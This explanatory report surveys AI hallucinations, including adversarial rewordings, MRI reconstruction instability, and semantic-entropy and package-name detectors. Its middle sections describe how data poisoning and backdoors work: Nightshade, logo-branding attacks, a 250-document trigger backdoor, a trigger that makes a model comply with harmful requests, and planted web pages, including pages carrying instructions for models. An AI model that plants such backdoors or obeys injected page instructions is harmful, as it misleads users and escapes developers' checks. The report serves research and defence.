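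Changing the temperature made no significant difference, which suggests that the elaboration is usually the model's most probable continuation rather than an accident of random sampling. Medical writers who name a test tend to go on to interpret it, and they rarely name tests that don't exist. A model that predicts such text well will therefore tend to interpret a test named in the prompt, even if it is invented. The style of the prompt may add to this. HLTH (2026), a trade publication, reported on a later study led by Omar, in which models tended to treat confident clinical language as true without checking the content.

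Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, ran a similar test in orthodontics. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the same 100 questions. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a non-existent bracket system listed among real ones. The study counted hallucinations in 89.8% of the 500 answers, but that figure includes every answer with a citation that software could not verify, so it does not measure how often models accepted false premises.

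The five models gave 225 answers to questions with an invented element, and 98 of those answers described a non-existent appliance at length without hedging. The models therefore accepted the false premise in at least 44% of these answers. The count comes from an automatic rule that looks for long answers without any phrase from a list of hedges, so it may misclassify some answers.

Allaf and Ozcan also classified errors by what a clinician might do after reading them, and judged that 13.0% of all answers contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. The rate varied little between models, from 10% to 16%. The same questions tended to mislead all of them, partly because most of these errors could occur only on questions with certain kinds of invented element. The questions were deliberately difficult, so none of these percentages describes ordinary use.

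A prompt that makes models more likely to reject invented details may also make them reject real ones. A real medical test can be so new or rare that it is missing from the training data, and a model that rejects every unfamiliar name would reject that test too. To judge a protective prompt, a hospital would need to measure how often the model rejects real details as well as how often it catches invented ones.

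### The same question in other words

Liang and colleagues changed only the wording of questions. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, and kept the 347 for which every model they tested gave the right answer the highest probability. One language model generated rewordings, and another filtered out those it classified as changing the meaning. Software then kept the remaining wordings that made a particular wrong answer most likely.

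An attack counted as a success if the model chose a wrong option and then gave a false or unfaithful explanation. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one of 30 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 37% |

These figures differ from ordinary error rates because a model that errs on only 2% of its attempts at a question has a 45% chance of erring at least once in 30 independent attempts. This explains how the original wording could "succeed" so often on questions that the models usually answered correctly. The difference between the columns is more informative and shows that wording matters.

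The successful rewordings were generally longer than the originals and used a more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that this obscures the point of the question. Rewording was less effective on subjects that mostly require recalling facts, such as law, than on those that require reasoning.

Some of the rewordings may have changed the question. Liang and colleagues report almost no errors of meaning, but they measured this with the same model that filtered the rewordings. When two people judged a sample, one agreed with 77% of the model's approvals and the other with 68%. If a rewording changed the meaning, a different answer may be correct, so the true effect of wording is probably smaller than the table suggests.

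Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, extended the idea to models that answer from a supplied text. They kept the text the same, so a failure could not come from a search that returned the wrong document. They tested ten models on 100 examples from each of three collections. The table shows how many answers that were faithful to the text became unfaithful after rewording, for five commercial models and one of the attack methods.

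| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 14% | 47% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25% | 22% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-5-chat | 16% | 10% | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51% | 40% | 57% |

The texts in the last column contradict common knowledge on purpose, and an answer counts as faithful only if it follows the text. If a text claims that water boils at 50°C at sea level and a rewording leads the model to answer 100°C, the attack counts as a success, even though the answer is now true. The other columns are therefore stronger evidence that rewording makes answers worse.

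Sharma and colleagues also count some refusals as failures. In 23% of the successful attacks with this method, the model refused, hedged or claimed to have too little information. Such an answer is unhelpful when the text contains the information, but a plain refusal makes no false claim about the subject. Reasoning errors were more common, at 29%.

In another test, similar to the old translation experiments, Sharma and colleagues added up to three irrelevant tokens to the end of an otherwise unchanged question. On general topics, the share of faithful answers fell from 98% to 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 100% to 94% for Qwen 3 4B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant across the tests. They describe their models as relatively small and mostly built to answer without extended reasoning, so the results may not carry over to the largest reasoning models.

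Neither team tested a defence. Possible defences include putting each question into a standard form before the model answers it, or asking it in several ways and comparing the answers. Both seem promising because the search selects unusually harmful wordings. If most other wordings get the right answer, rewording an attacker's question again might undo the attack. However, rewording could also change the meaning of an honest user's question.

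### Made-up words that call up pictures

Image generators can respond consistently to words that mean nothing to people. In 2022 Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis noticed that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often put gibberish text in its pictures. When they used some of this text as prompts, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" often produced birds, and they suggested that the system had a hidden vocabulary. Critics found that adding other words to the prompt changed the effect of some of these phrases, whereas words in a real vocabulary should keep their meaning more reliably.

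A simpler explanation is that the text encoder splits an unfamiliar word into tokens that also occur in other words. It cannot flag a word as nonexistent, so the denoising network receives numbers for gibberish just as it does for English. "Apoploe" begins with pieces that resemble the starts of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names for the swift and weaver families. If the training captions contained many such names, those pieces could make the model more likely to produce pictures of birds.

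Raphaël Millière tested a related idea in 2022 by making up words. He joined fragments of the words for "birds" in several European languages, and the resulting word produced pictures of birds. The effect is repeatable because the encoder splits the same string the same way every time.

These experiments suggest that an encoder can connect pieces of words to pictures even when the whole word has no meaning, but they don't show that it has a secret language with its own grammar. They date from 2022, and newer generators that use a different encoder, or a language model that rewrites prompts first, may respond differently.

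If a meaningless prompt produces a picture of birds, the picture is not clearly a hallucination, because the prompt has no content for it to contradict. It is a hallucination if the user meant something else. For example, someone might misspell the name of a rare plant and get a picture of a bird, and the same splitting of words could be the cause.

### Two images with nearly the same measurement

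Software reconstructs an MRI picture from the scanner's measurements. To save time, a hospital may take fewer measurements than the picture has pixels. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 65,536 values. If the scanner records a quarter as many, the picture can vary in 49,152 independent ways without changing the measurements. Mathematicians call this set of undetectable changes the kernel, or null space. A neural network fills in the missing information using what it has learned from real scans.

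Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, prove that this can make a network unstable. Imagine a picture with only two pixels and a scanner that takes one measurement:

measurement = left pixel + 0.01 × right pixel

In a two-pixel picture of a healthy patient, the left pixel is 1 and the right pixel is 0. In a picture of a patient with a tumour, both are 1. The measurement is 1.00 for the healthy patient and 1.01 for the patient with the tumour. Suppose a network has learned to recover both pictures perfectly from these measurements. If a disturbance adds 0.01 to the healthy patient's measurement, a tumour appears in the picture, and if it subtracts 0.01 from the other patient's measurement, the tumour disappears from the picture. In both cases, the picture changes 100 times as much as the measurement.

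The theorem covers any pair of images, x and x′, that meets these conditions for some small number η:

- The measurement process is linear, and the reconstruction method is continuous (its output never jumps).
- The method recovers each image from its own measurements with an error below η.
- The two sets of measurements differ by at most η.

Near the measurements of x, there must then be a disturbance no larger than η that changes the output, relative to its own size, by at least:

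(distance between x and x′ − 2η) / η

Each recovered picture lies within η of the correct one, so the two recovered pictures must be almost as far apart as the originals, which gives the numerator. In the two-pixel example, with η at 0.01, the formula gives (1 − 0.02)/0.01, or 98, just below the actual value of 100. The theorem also guarantees that small disturbances can create and erase details, provided that adding the same image to two others never changes the distance between them, as is the case for ordinary measures of distance.

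Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to recover a brain image with and without a small added tumour. The tumour had a size of 0.4 across all its pixels but changed the measurements by only about 0.0056. One small disturbance made the network add the tumour to the healthy image, and another made it remove the tumour from the image that had it.

An older method that does not learn from examples stayed stable but did not show the tumour. The network's apparent success therefore depended on a difference in the data that was too small to rely on. Requiring the picture to reproduce the measurements would not help, because the correct versions of both pictures already reproduce them.

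Random noise can also cause these errors without an attacker. Gottschling and colleagues added 100 random noise patterns to the input of another MRI network, and the worst of them produced a false dark area. They prove that harmful disturbances fill a small region around the worst one, so random noise has some chance of landing there. But the basic theorem does not give the region's size, so the chance could be tiny.

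The unstable network responds too sharply to changes in its input, unlike the smoothing that produces six-fingered hands in diffusion models, where the learned function changes too gradually.

### Details that the data cannot settle

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that a more stable network can't solve the problem if the measurements fit more than one image. Suppose the two-pixel scanner reads 1.005, with noise of up to 0.01 in either direction. Either patient could have produced this reading, so any single picture the method returns must be wrong for at least one of them, and a half-bright tumour would be wrong for both.

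Iagaru and colleagues derive limits on the size of invented details from this. They call a reconstruction consistent if it would produce the recorded measurements to within the noise. For given measurements, they consider all realistic images that fit and find the distance between the two that differ most, which is 1 in the example. A consistent method that always returns a realistic image cannot invent a detail larger than that distance.

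Invented details smaller than half of it are harder to avoid. Under the theorem, any method, including a diffusion model, will invent some of them if it always returns realistic images and is either very stable or consistent with little variation among its answers. The remedy is to change the measurements, for example by taking more of them or reducing the noise. A method could also fall outside the theorem by returning several clearly different images, which would at least show a doctor that the scan was inconclusive.

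Adding noise during training, a milder technique related to robust training, does not guarantee protection against altered inputs. It can make the network more stable, but a network that is too stable may produce the same image for two different patients.

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on small pictures of handwritten digits. They used software to shrink each picture and trained networks to restore it. A network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on the first 100 test digits. Two others trained with noise did hallucinate, and the one trained with more noise hallucinated more. This agrees with the theory, because noise increases the number of digits that fit a given shrunken picture.

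They also propose two ways to check a reconstruction without knowing the true image. One searches a large collection for realistic images that fit the measurements and selects the two that differ most. Half the distance between them is the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. If one image shows a tumour and the other doesn't, a reconstruction from those measurements shouldn't be trusted to show whether there is a tumour. But the collection may contain no image that fits, as usually happened with the MRI data they used. A limited collection can also miss the most different pair, so the estimated error may be too low.

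The other check tests a particular detail, such as a cyst that a radiologist suspects is false. The radiologist can replace the cyst with healthy tissue from another scan, and the software keeps only the part of that change that the scanner can't detect. If the altered picture still looks realistic and shows no cyst, the measurements don't establish that the cyst exists, though it may still be real. If the picture now looks wrong, the measurements support the cyst. This check requires a known, linear measurement process, and someone has to choose a suitable replacement and judge whether the result is realistic.

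Hospitals have reason to want such checks. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of Deep Resolve Boost, software that speeds up MRI scans. Image quality was at least as good as in standard scans in 95.7% of sequences. But although nobody had tampered with the measurements, new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and some resembled disease. In two patients, other scans confirmed that the apparent abnormalities were not there.

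### False premises from honest users

A doctor might misremember the name of a blood test and ask a chatbot what a high result means. That prompt could be identical to one that Omar and colleagues wrote to provoke an error. The doctor wants a correct answer, so the question is not an attack, but it exposes the same weakness. An invented explanation could do more harm here because the doctor may act on it.

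Most of the altered inputs in these experiments have an honest counterpart.

| Altered input | How it could happen honestly | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Extra token in a sentence to translate | A typing error | The model memorised an example without learning a general rule |
| Fabricated medical detail | A misremembered name | The model continues from what the prompt takes for granted |
| Reworded question | A user happens to choose the same words | The model's answer depends on wording as well as meaning |
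| Made-up word in an image prompt | A misspelling | The encoder connects fragments of words to pictures |
| Disturbed scan measurements | Noise or a patient's movement | Different images fit nearly the same data |

These errors occur more often when someone is trying to cause them. If one wording in 10,000 misleads a model, an honest user will rarely choose it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Error rates from a deliberate search therefore show how badly a model can fail but do not estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. False premises are an exception, because ordinary users often ask questions that contain mistakes.

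A model should correct a question that rests on a false premise, whereas a stray token or a new wording should not change its answer. In the Freedonia example from Liu and colleagues, the user places the fictional country above New York and asks for its capital. The model invents one, although it has a document that explains the mistake and takes priority over the user.

The user can't always have lower priority, though. A doctor who writes that a patient has a rash knows something the model can't check, so the model should normally accept it. If the doctor names a disease that doesn't exist, medical references are the better authority. A single sentence can contain both kinds of claim, so a useful medical chatbot has to accept the report of a rash and question the disease. The prompt alone may not reveal whether the name came from a tired doctor or from someone testing the system, so the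 chatbot has to do this in either case.

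## Errors planted through training data or retrieved documents

An attacker who can't alter an honest user's question can still alter the model's training data or the documents it retrieves while answering. Poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the trained model produces faulty outputs. Planting a document means publishing a false page, or slipping one into a company's files, hoping that a model will retrieve it during a search.

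The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two kinds of poisoning. Some attacks make a model worse in general, for instance by swapping the labels on training examples. Backdoors leave the model accurate on ordinary inputs and cause a chosen error only when a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a sentence, a faint pattern in a picture or a style of writing. An attacker can also poison a single subject without a special trigger.

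| Method | When the error appears | Who can set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted poisoning | On ordinary requests of many kinds | Any user |
| Targeted poisoning | When a request concerns the chosen subject | Any user who asks about it |
| Backdoor | When the input contains the trigger | Someone who knows the trigger or happens to use it |
| Planted document | When a search returns the document | Any user whose question leads to it |

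A backdoor triggered by a random string of characters is useful mainly to people who know the string, whereas a false claim about a drug can reach every patient who asks about it. Errors from planted documents are the easiest to fix, because they usually stop once the page is removed. Poisoned training data has a lasting effect on the model, and repairing the model can mean retraining it from scratch.

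### Why a few examples can be enough

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that an attacker who wants to corrupt one concept in an image generator only has to outweigh the clean training pictures of that concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, only 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000, contain the word "dragon". Poisoning a large image generator had looked impractical because untargeted attacks on classifiers typically had to control about 20% of the training examples, which would be 120 million pictures in a collection this large.

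They tested the idea on a model trained from scratch on one million captioned pictures, with an average of 2,260 related to each concept. The number of poisoned pictures needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept, averaging about 2% of that number. The table applies this percentage to a typical concept in three collections.

| Whole collection | Clean pictures of the concept | Poisoned pictures needed | Share of the whole |
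|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,260 | 45 | 0.0045% |
| 2 million, no more of this concept | 2,260 | 45 | 0.0023% |
| 2 million, twice as many of this concept | 4,520 | 90 | 0.0045% |

The danger depends on the poisoned share of pictures related to the targeted concept, not of the whole collection, so doubling the collection with unrelated pictures gives no protection. This also makes common concepts hard to poison. In LAION-Aesthetic, about 72,000 pictures relate to "alien" and about 10 million to "night". At 2% of related pictures, an attacker would need about 1,400 for "alien" and 200,000 for "night". These figures extrapolate from a much smaller model, so they serve to illustrate the difference between concepts, not as estimates of what a real attack would take.

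### Nightshade and the word "dog"

The simplest way to make an image model draw cats when asked for dogs is to train it on pictures of cats captioned as dogs. Shan and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 such pairs, and software that compares captions with pictures caught 89% of them. Their tool, Nightshade, instead alters real pictures of dogs so slightly that people still see a dog, but the features an image model extracts resemble those of a cat. With 50 of these pictures in the training data, 70–80% of the generated images no longer showed the requested concept, and with 200 the share was above 84%.

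The often-quoted figure of about 100 poisoned pictures for Nightshade comes from experiments that updated models which were already trained. The three large models, including Stable Diffusion XL, had already seen an average of 986,000 clean pictures related to each concept, and 2% of that is nearly 20,000. Shan and colleagues then updated them on 100,000 new pictures. If the word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, only about 100 of the new pictures would have it in their captions, so the poison was about as common as the new clean pictures it competed with. The result is a concern for developers who keep updating a model on newly collected pictures, but it doesn't show that 100 pictures could corrupt a large generator during its original training.

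The damage also spread to related words. When 100 pictures targeted one concept, prompts for its closest neighbours (such as "puppy" for "dog") failed 76% of the time, so choosing a synonym usually did not avoid the problem. Prompts for distant concepts failed 5% of the time, no more often than in a clean model.

Poisoning 250 concepts at once degraded even the model's pictures of unrelated things and raised its FID from 15.0 to 39.6. At 100 poisoned pictures per concept, the attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones. One training picture in five was therefore poisoned, which is close to the proportion that older attacks on classifiers needed.

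The researchers offered Nightshade to artists as a deterrent against companies that train on their work without permission, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Their tests suggested the poisoned pictures would be hard to filter out. Checking captions against pictures found only 47% of the poisoned examples, and discarding those lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%. Replacing every caption with one written by software hardly helped either, because the software also described the pictures as dogs. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

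In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that learned to recognise pictures treated with Nightshade and similar tools and to remove much of the alteration. Shan and colleagues had argued that Nightshade would still protect artists' work if developers could detect it, because a developer who discards the treated pictures is no longer training on them. That argument fails if the developer can clean the pictures and train on them.

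### Logos that nobody requested

Nightshade is triggered by an ordinary word in the prompt, but in *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made models add a company's logo to pictures without any particular word in the prompt. They blended the logo into training pictures, for example on a bag or a wall, and left the captions unchanged. Given the prompt "A photo of a backpack on a sunny hill", a model trained further on these pictures could then put the logo on the backpack.

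This required far more poisoned pictures. With a collection of general pictures, the logo appeared in 10.5% of the generated pictures when a quarter of the training pictures contained it, and in 45.0% when all of them did. In another test, the researchers put the logo only on backpacks and then prompted the model for backpacks. Poisoning 5% of the collection made the logo appear in 48.5% of the generated pictures.

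The difference fits the counting argument. If the logo is supposed to appear everywhere, every training picture without it is a counterexample, whereas if it is supposed to appear on backpacks, the counterexamples are mainly pictures of backpacks without it. An attacker is unlikely to control a quarter of a web-scale collection, but Jang and colleagues consider an attacker who chooses every picture in an attractive dataset and uploads it to a sharing site, where hobbyists use it to customise their models.

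When checking pictures one at a time, human reviewers rarely rejected the altered ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected them about as often as it rejected clean ones. GPT-4o could pick out the repeated logo when the researchers gave it several pictures at once and asked about the set. They did not develop this into a filter for large collections because it takes too much computation. A second model trained on the first model's pictures also learned to draw the logo.

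### The 250-document study

Text models also appear to be vulnerable to small amounts of poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

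The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

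Souly and colleagues measured success by how unpredictable the text became after the trigger, on a scale called perplexity. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and every model poisoned with 250 documents ended above 200. In further tests on existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

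A plausible reason is that no clean document contains a made-up trigger, so adding clean text does not contradict what the model learns from the poisoned documents. Larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn, which could offset any remaining dilution.

The same reasoning suggests that 250 documents would not be enough for every kind of error. A false claim about a well-known subject competes with all the accurate text about it, just as poisoned examples of "dog" compete with accurate ones. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents, or whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Their largest model was also small by 2026 standards.

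### What the follow-ups found

It is unclear whether poisoned text posted on the web would reach a training set, because a crawler has to collect the page and the text has to survive extraction and filtering. Earlier research concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). That paper follows injected text through each stage for web pages in general. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that such content can get through realistic versions of this process. It also cites work in which the trigger never appeared in the training text, so a developer could not find the poison by searching for the trigger.

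Later training is a second obstacle, though the evidence on its effect conflicts. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had deliberately trained into models survived clean safety training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor while teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. But in a test with less poisoned data, further training on clean human preferences deactivated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. How long a backdoor lasts evidently depends on how it was planted and what training follows.

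The near-constant number may not be a general law either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes models trained on text mixed with gibberish or with French translations. Their sensitivity, measured at several points during training, changed as training went on and varied with model size. A count established for one trigger and one training schedule is therefore at best a rough guide for another.

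### Medical misinformation

The gibberish backdoor shows how easily a model can learn something harmful, but patients would not mistake gibberish for advice. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, concerns errors that people might believe. The researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors.

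That share is one token in 100,000, about six times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The two figures are hard to compare because the behaviours differ so much. False medical claims have to compete with accurate text on the same subject, and an ordinary question can bring them out without a trigger.

The amount of accurate text varies widely by subject. Of the medical terms that the researchers counted in The Pile, those related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. If text follows the same pattern as Nightshade's pictures, a false claim about an obscure drug would need far fewer documents than one about blood pressure. An attacker's easiest targets would then be rare subjects, which are also where a model is most likely to invent something without any poisoning.

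*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes in its advice to hospitals that the corrupted models could still do well on common medical tests. A test made up mostly of standard questions may contain none about the poisoned subject. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a press report, the researchers proposed a different check that could catch about nine-tenths of the harmful content. The remaining tenth could still do damage, but such a filter can be used without knowing who planted the misinformation, or whether anyone did.

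### False pages that a search returns

When a chatbot searches the web, an attacker can plant errors in its answers without access to its training data, because the chatbot can retrieve a false page as soon as a search engine lists it.

In 2026 the journalist Thomas Germain tried this by publishing a page on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog-eaters among technology journalists, with himself first (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC, 2026). He based the ranking on a championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search were repeating his claims. The claims must have come through search, because developers do not retrain and release a chatbot overnight.

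The page succeeded partly because it had no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no searches for the topic. The topic was what researchers call a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A data void is the search equivalent of a rare concept in training data.

Whether governments exploit this is more disputed. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested them on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and asked about each story in an innocent, a leading and a malign way. Of the 450 answers,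 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither, according to the text held by the AI Incident Database.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. Working from two cities, they asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 disputed the claim or called it unverified. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

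The choice of questions could explain much of the gap. Three of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions were about stories that reputable media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to these cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the ten narrower questions, at a rate of about 11%. NewsGuard's figure combines innocent and malign questions. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet Russian disinformation, and both are based on chatbots from early 2025.

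Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. They argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the chatbots, its sites should turn up in answers to broad questions as well as narrow ones. This inference seems too strong. Planted pages should work best where little else exists, as Germain's did, so a partly successful campaign would also produce citations confined to obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at voids, but note that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it. That is evidence against careful targeting, but it doesn't show that the pages have no effect where they happen to fill a gap.

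Lawfare attributes the errors to both causes, which fits the evidence better. The practical advice is similar either way, because reliable reporting on a neglected subject makes false pages about it less influential, whatever their publishers intended.

A planted page can also contain instructions for the model instead of false facts, such as an order to recommend a certain product. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, this risk is often more pressing for medical tools that search for documents than poisoned training data is.

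### Does a model that repeats planted falsehoods hallucinate?

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that hallucination explains their results. They found no invented web addresses, and several chatbots gave the same false answers, which would be unlikely if each had made up its own. This evidence concerns what caused the answers, but whether they count as hallucinations depends on the reference they are checked against, as it did for the planted page about the bridge.

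If hallucination is judged against facts about the world, a chatbot hallucinates when it calls Germain a champion hot-dog-eater, but not when it says "Germain's website ranks him first", which is true of the website. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing the false claim presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Such an answer may contain no false claim and still mislead a reader who has never heard of the Pravda network.

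A chatbot that faithfully repeats a retrieved page does not hallucinate if its answer is judged against that page. A search can also return pages that contradict one another, a problem that *HealthContradict* examines for medical questions. In that case, the evaluator also has to decide which page has priority.

Training data is a less definite source than a single page because its documents can contradict each other. Suppose 98 documents describe a drug correctly and two planted ones do not. If a model repeats the planted claim, its output matches two documents and contradicts the other 98. An evaluator who accepts support from any document would not call this a hallucination, but one who follows the majority would.

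The outputs of the image attacks have to be judged against the user's request. By that standard, a cat drawn for someone who asked for a dog is a hallucination. The cat also doesn't match the poisoned examples as people see them, because those show dogs with captions about dogs. The unrequested logo is more like the lighthouse on the beach, and is an error only if the user asked for a plain backpack. The gibberish backdoor doesn't produce a hallucination when judged against either the world or the source, because random tokens contain no claim that anyone could check.

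## Telling a random failure from an engineered one

If a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong, the answer alone does not show whether the model made up the date or learned it from a planted page. Here, a "random failure" is an error that nobody arranged, and an "engineered failure" is one that someone arranged through the input, the data, the training or the instructions. An error recurs if it usually comes back when someone repeats the same input. Either kind of failure can recur or not, though people may also use "random" to mean that an error doesn't recur.

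| | Seldom comes back | Usually comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody arranged it | An invented birthday | A false package name |
| Someone arranged it | A hostile prompt that happens to work once | A backdoor, whenever its trigger is present |

How often a false answer recurs doesn't reliably show whether someone engineered it. Accidental errors can vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, but they can also repeat. Models can recommend the same non-existent package (a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name) again and again without anyone intending it. Engineered failures also differ in how often they recur. A hostile rewording may produce a false answer on only one attempt in thirty, whereas a well-planted backdoor works nearly every time.

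Recurrence also depends on the decoding settings. With greedy decoding, a model would give the same invented birthday on every attempt, so testing for recurrence requires sampling at an ordinary temperature. Even then, the test only measures how likely the model is to give that answer, and can't show whether anyone intended it to.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

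The software first asks the model the same question about ten times at a temperature of 1. A language model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, the software measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of P × ln P)

P is the probability of a group, which the software estimates from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it. If those are unavailable, the share of answers in each group works about as well. Suppose ten attempts at a birthday question give these results:

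| Meaning | Answers | P | −P × ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | 4 | .4 | .37 |
| 15 June | 3 | .3 | .36 |
| 1 January | 2 | .2 | .32 |
| 9 March | 1 | .1 | .23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.28. Ten different dates would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, and ten matching dates would give 0. Without the grouping, "3 July" and "He was born on July 3rd" would count as different answers, and a model could seem uncertain only because it varied its wording.

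Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, semantic entropy rated the incorrect one as less certain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy without the grouping. The grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service once as 1998 and twice as 1 October 1998, the software put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

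Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model recommends the same false package in all ten attempts, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. A planted claim that the model has learned thoroughly also scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained errors.

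A high entropy score does not rule out an engineered failure either. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. Ten samples of that gibberish would probably have nothing in common, so their entropy would be high even though someone induced the failure deliberately.

Most later detectors also miss stable errors because they too rely on disagreement between answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups, which should help with cases like the launch date. It also uses a form of entropy that can give rare meanings more or less weight. Li and Du report steadier estimates from small numbers of samples, but ten copies of one false name would still show almost no disagreement. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026) flags words in an answer that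 seldom occur in the model's other answers, so it would not flag a false name that occurs in all of them.

In 2025 Huan Ma and colleagues proposed semantic energy, a measure for cases where the samples agree. It uses the model's raw scores, which contain information that is lost in conversion to probabilities. The measure may catch some stable guesses, but a model that has learned a planted claim well could also give that claim high raw scores.

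### False package names that keep coming back

Python and JavaScript programmers usually download packages from the public registries PyPI and npm, and a model that writes code often names the packages the code needs. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and compared the package names with lists from the registries. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open models.

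To test whether the errors recurred, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. If a name had an independent 50% chance of appearing each time, it would appear in all ten runs less than 0.1% of the time, so many of the false names were highly probable outputs for the model. Restricting the model to its more probable tokens therefore did not help, and slightly raised the average rate of false names.

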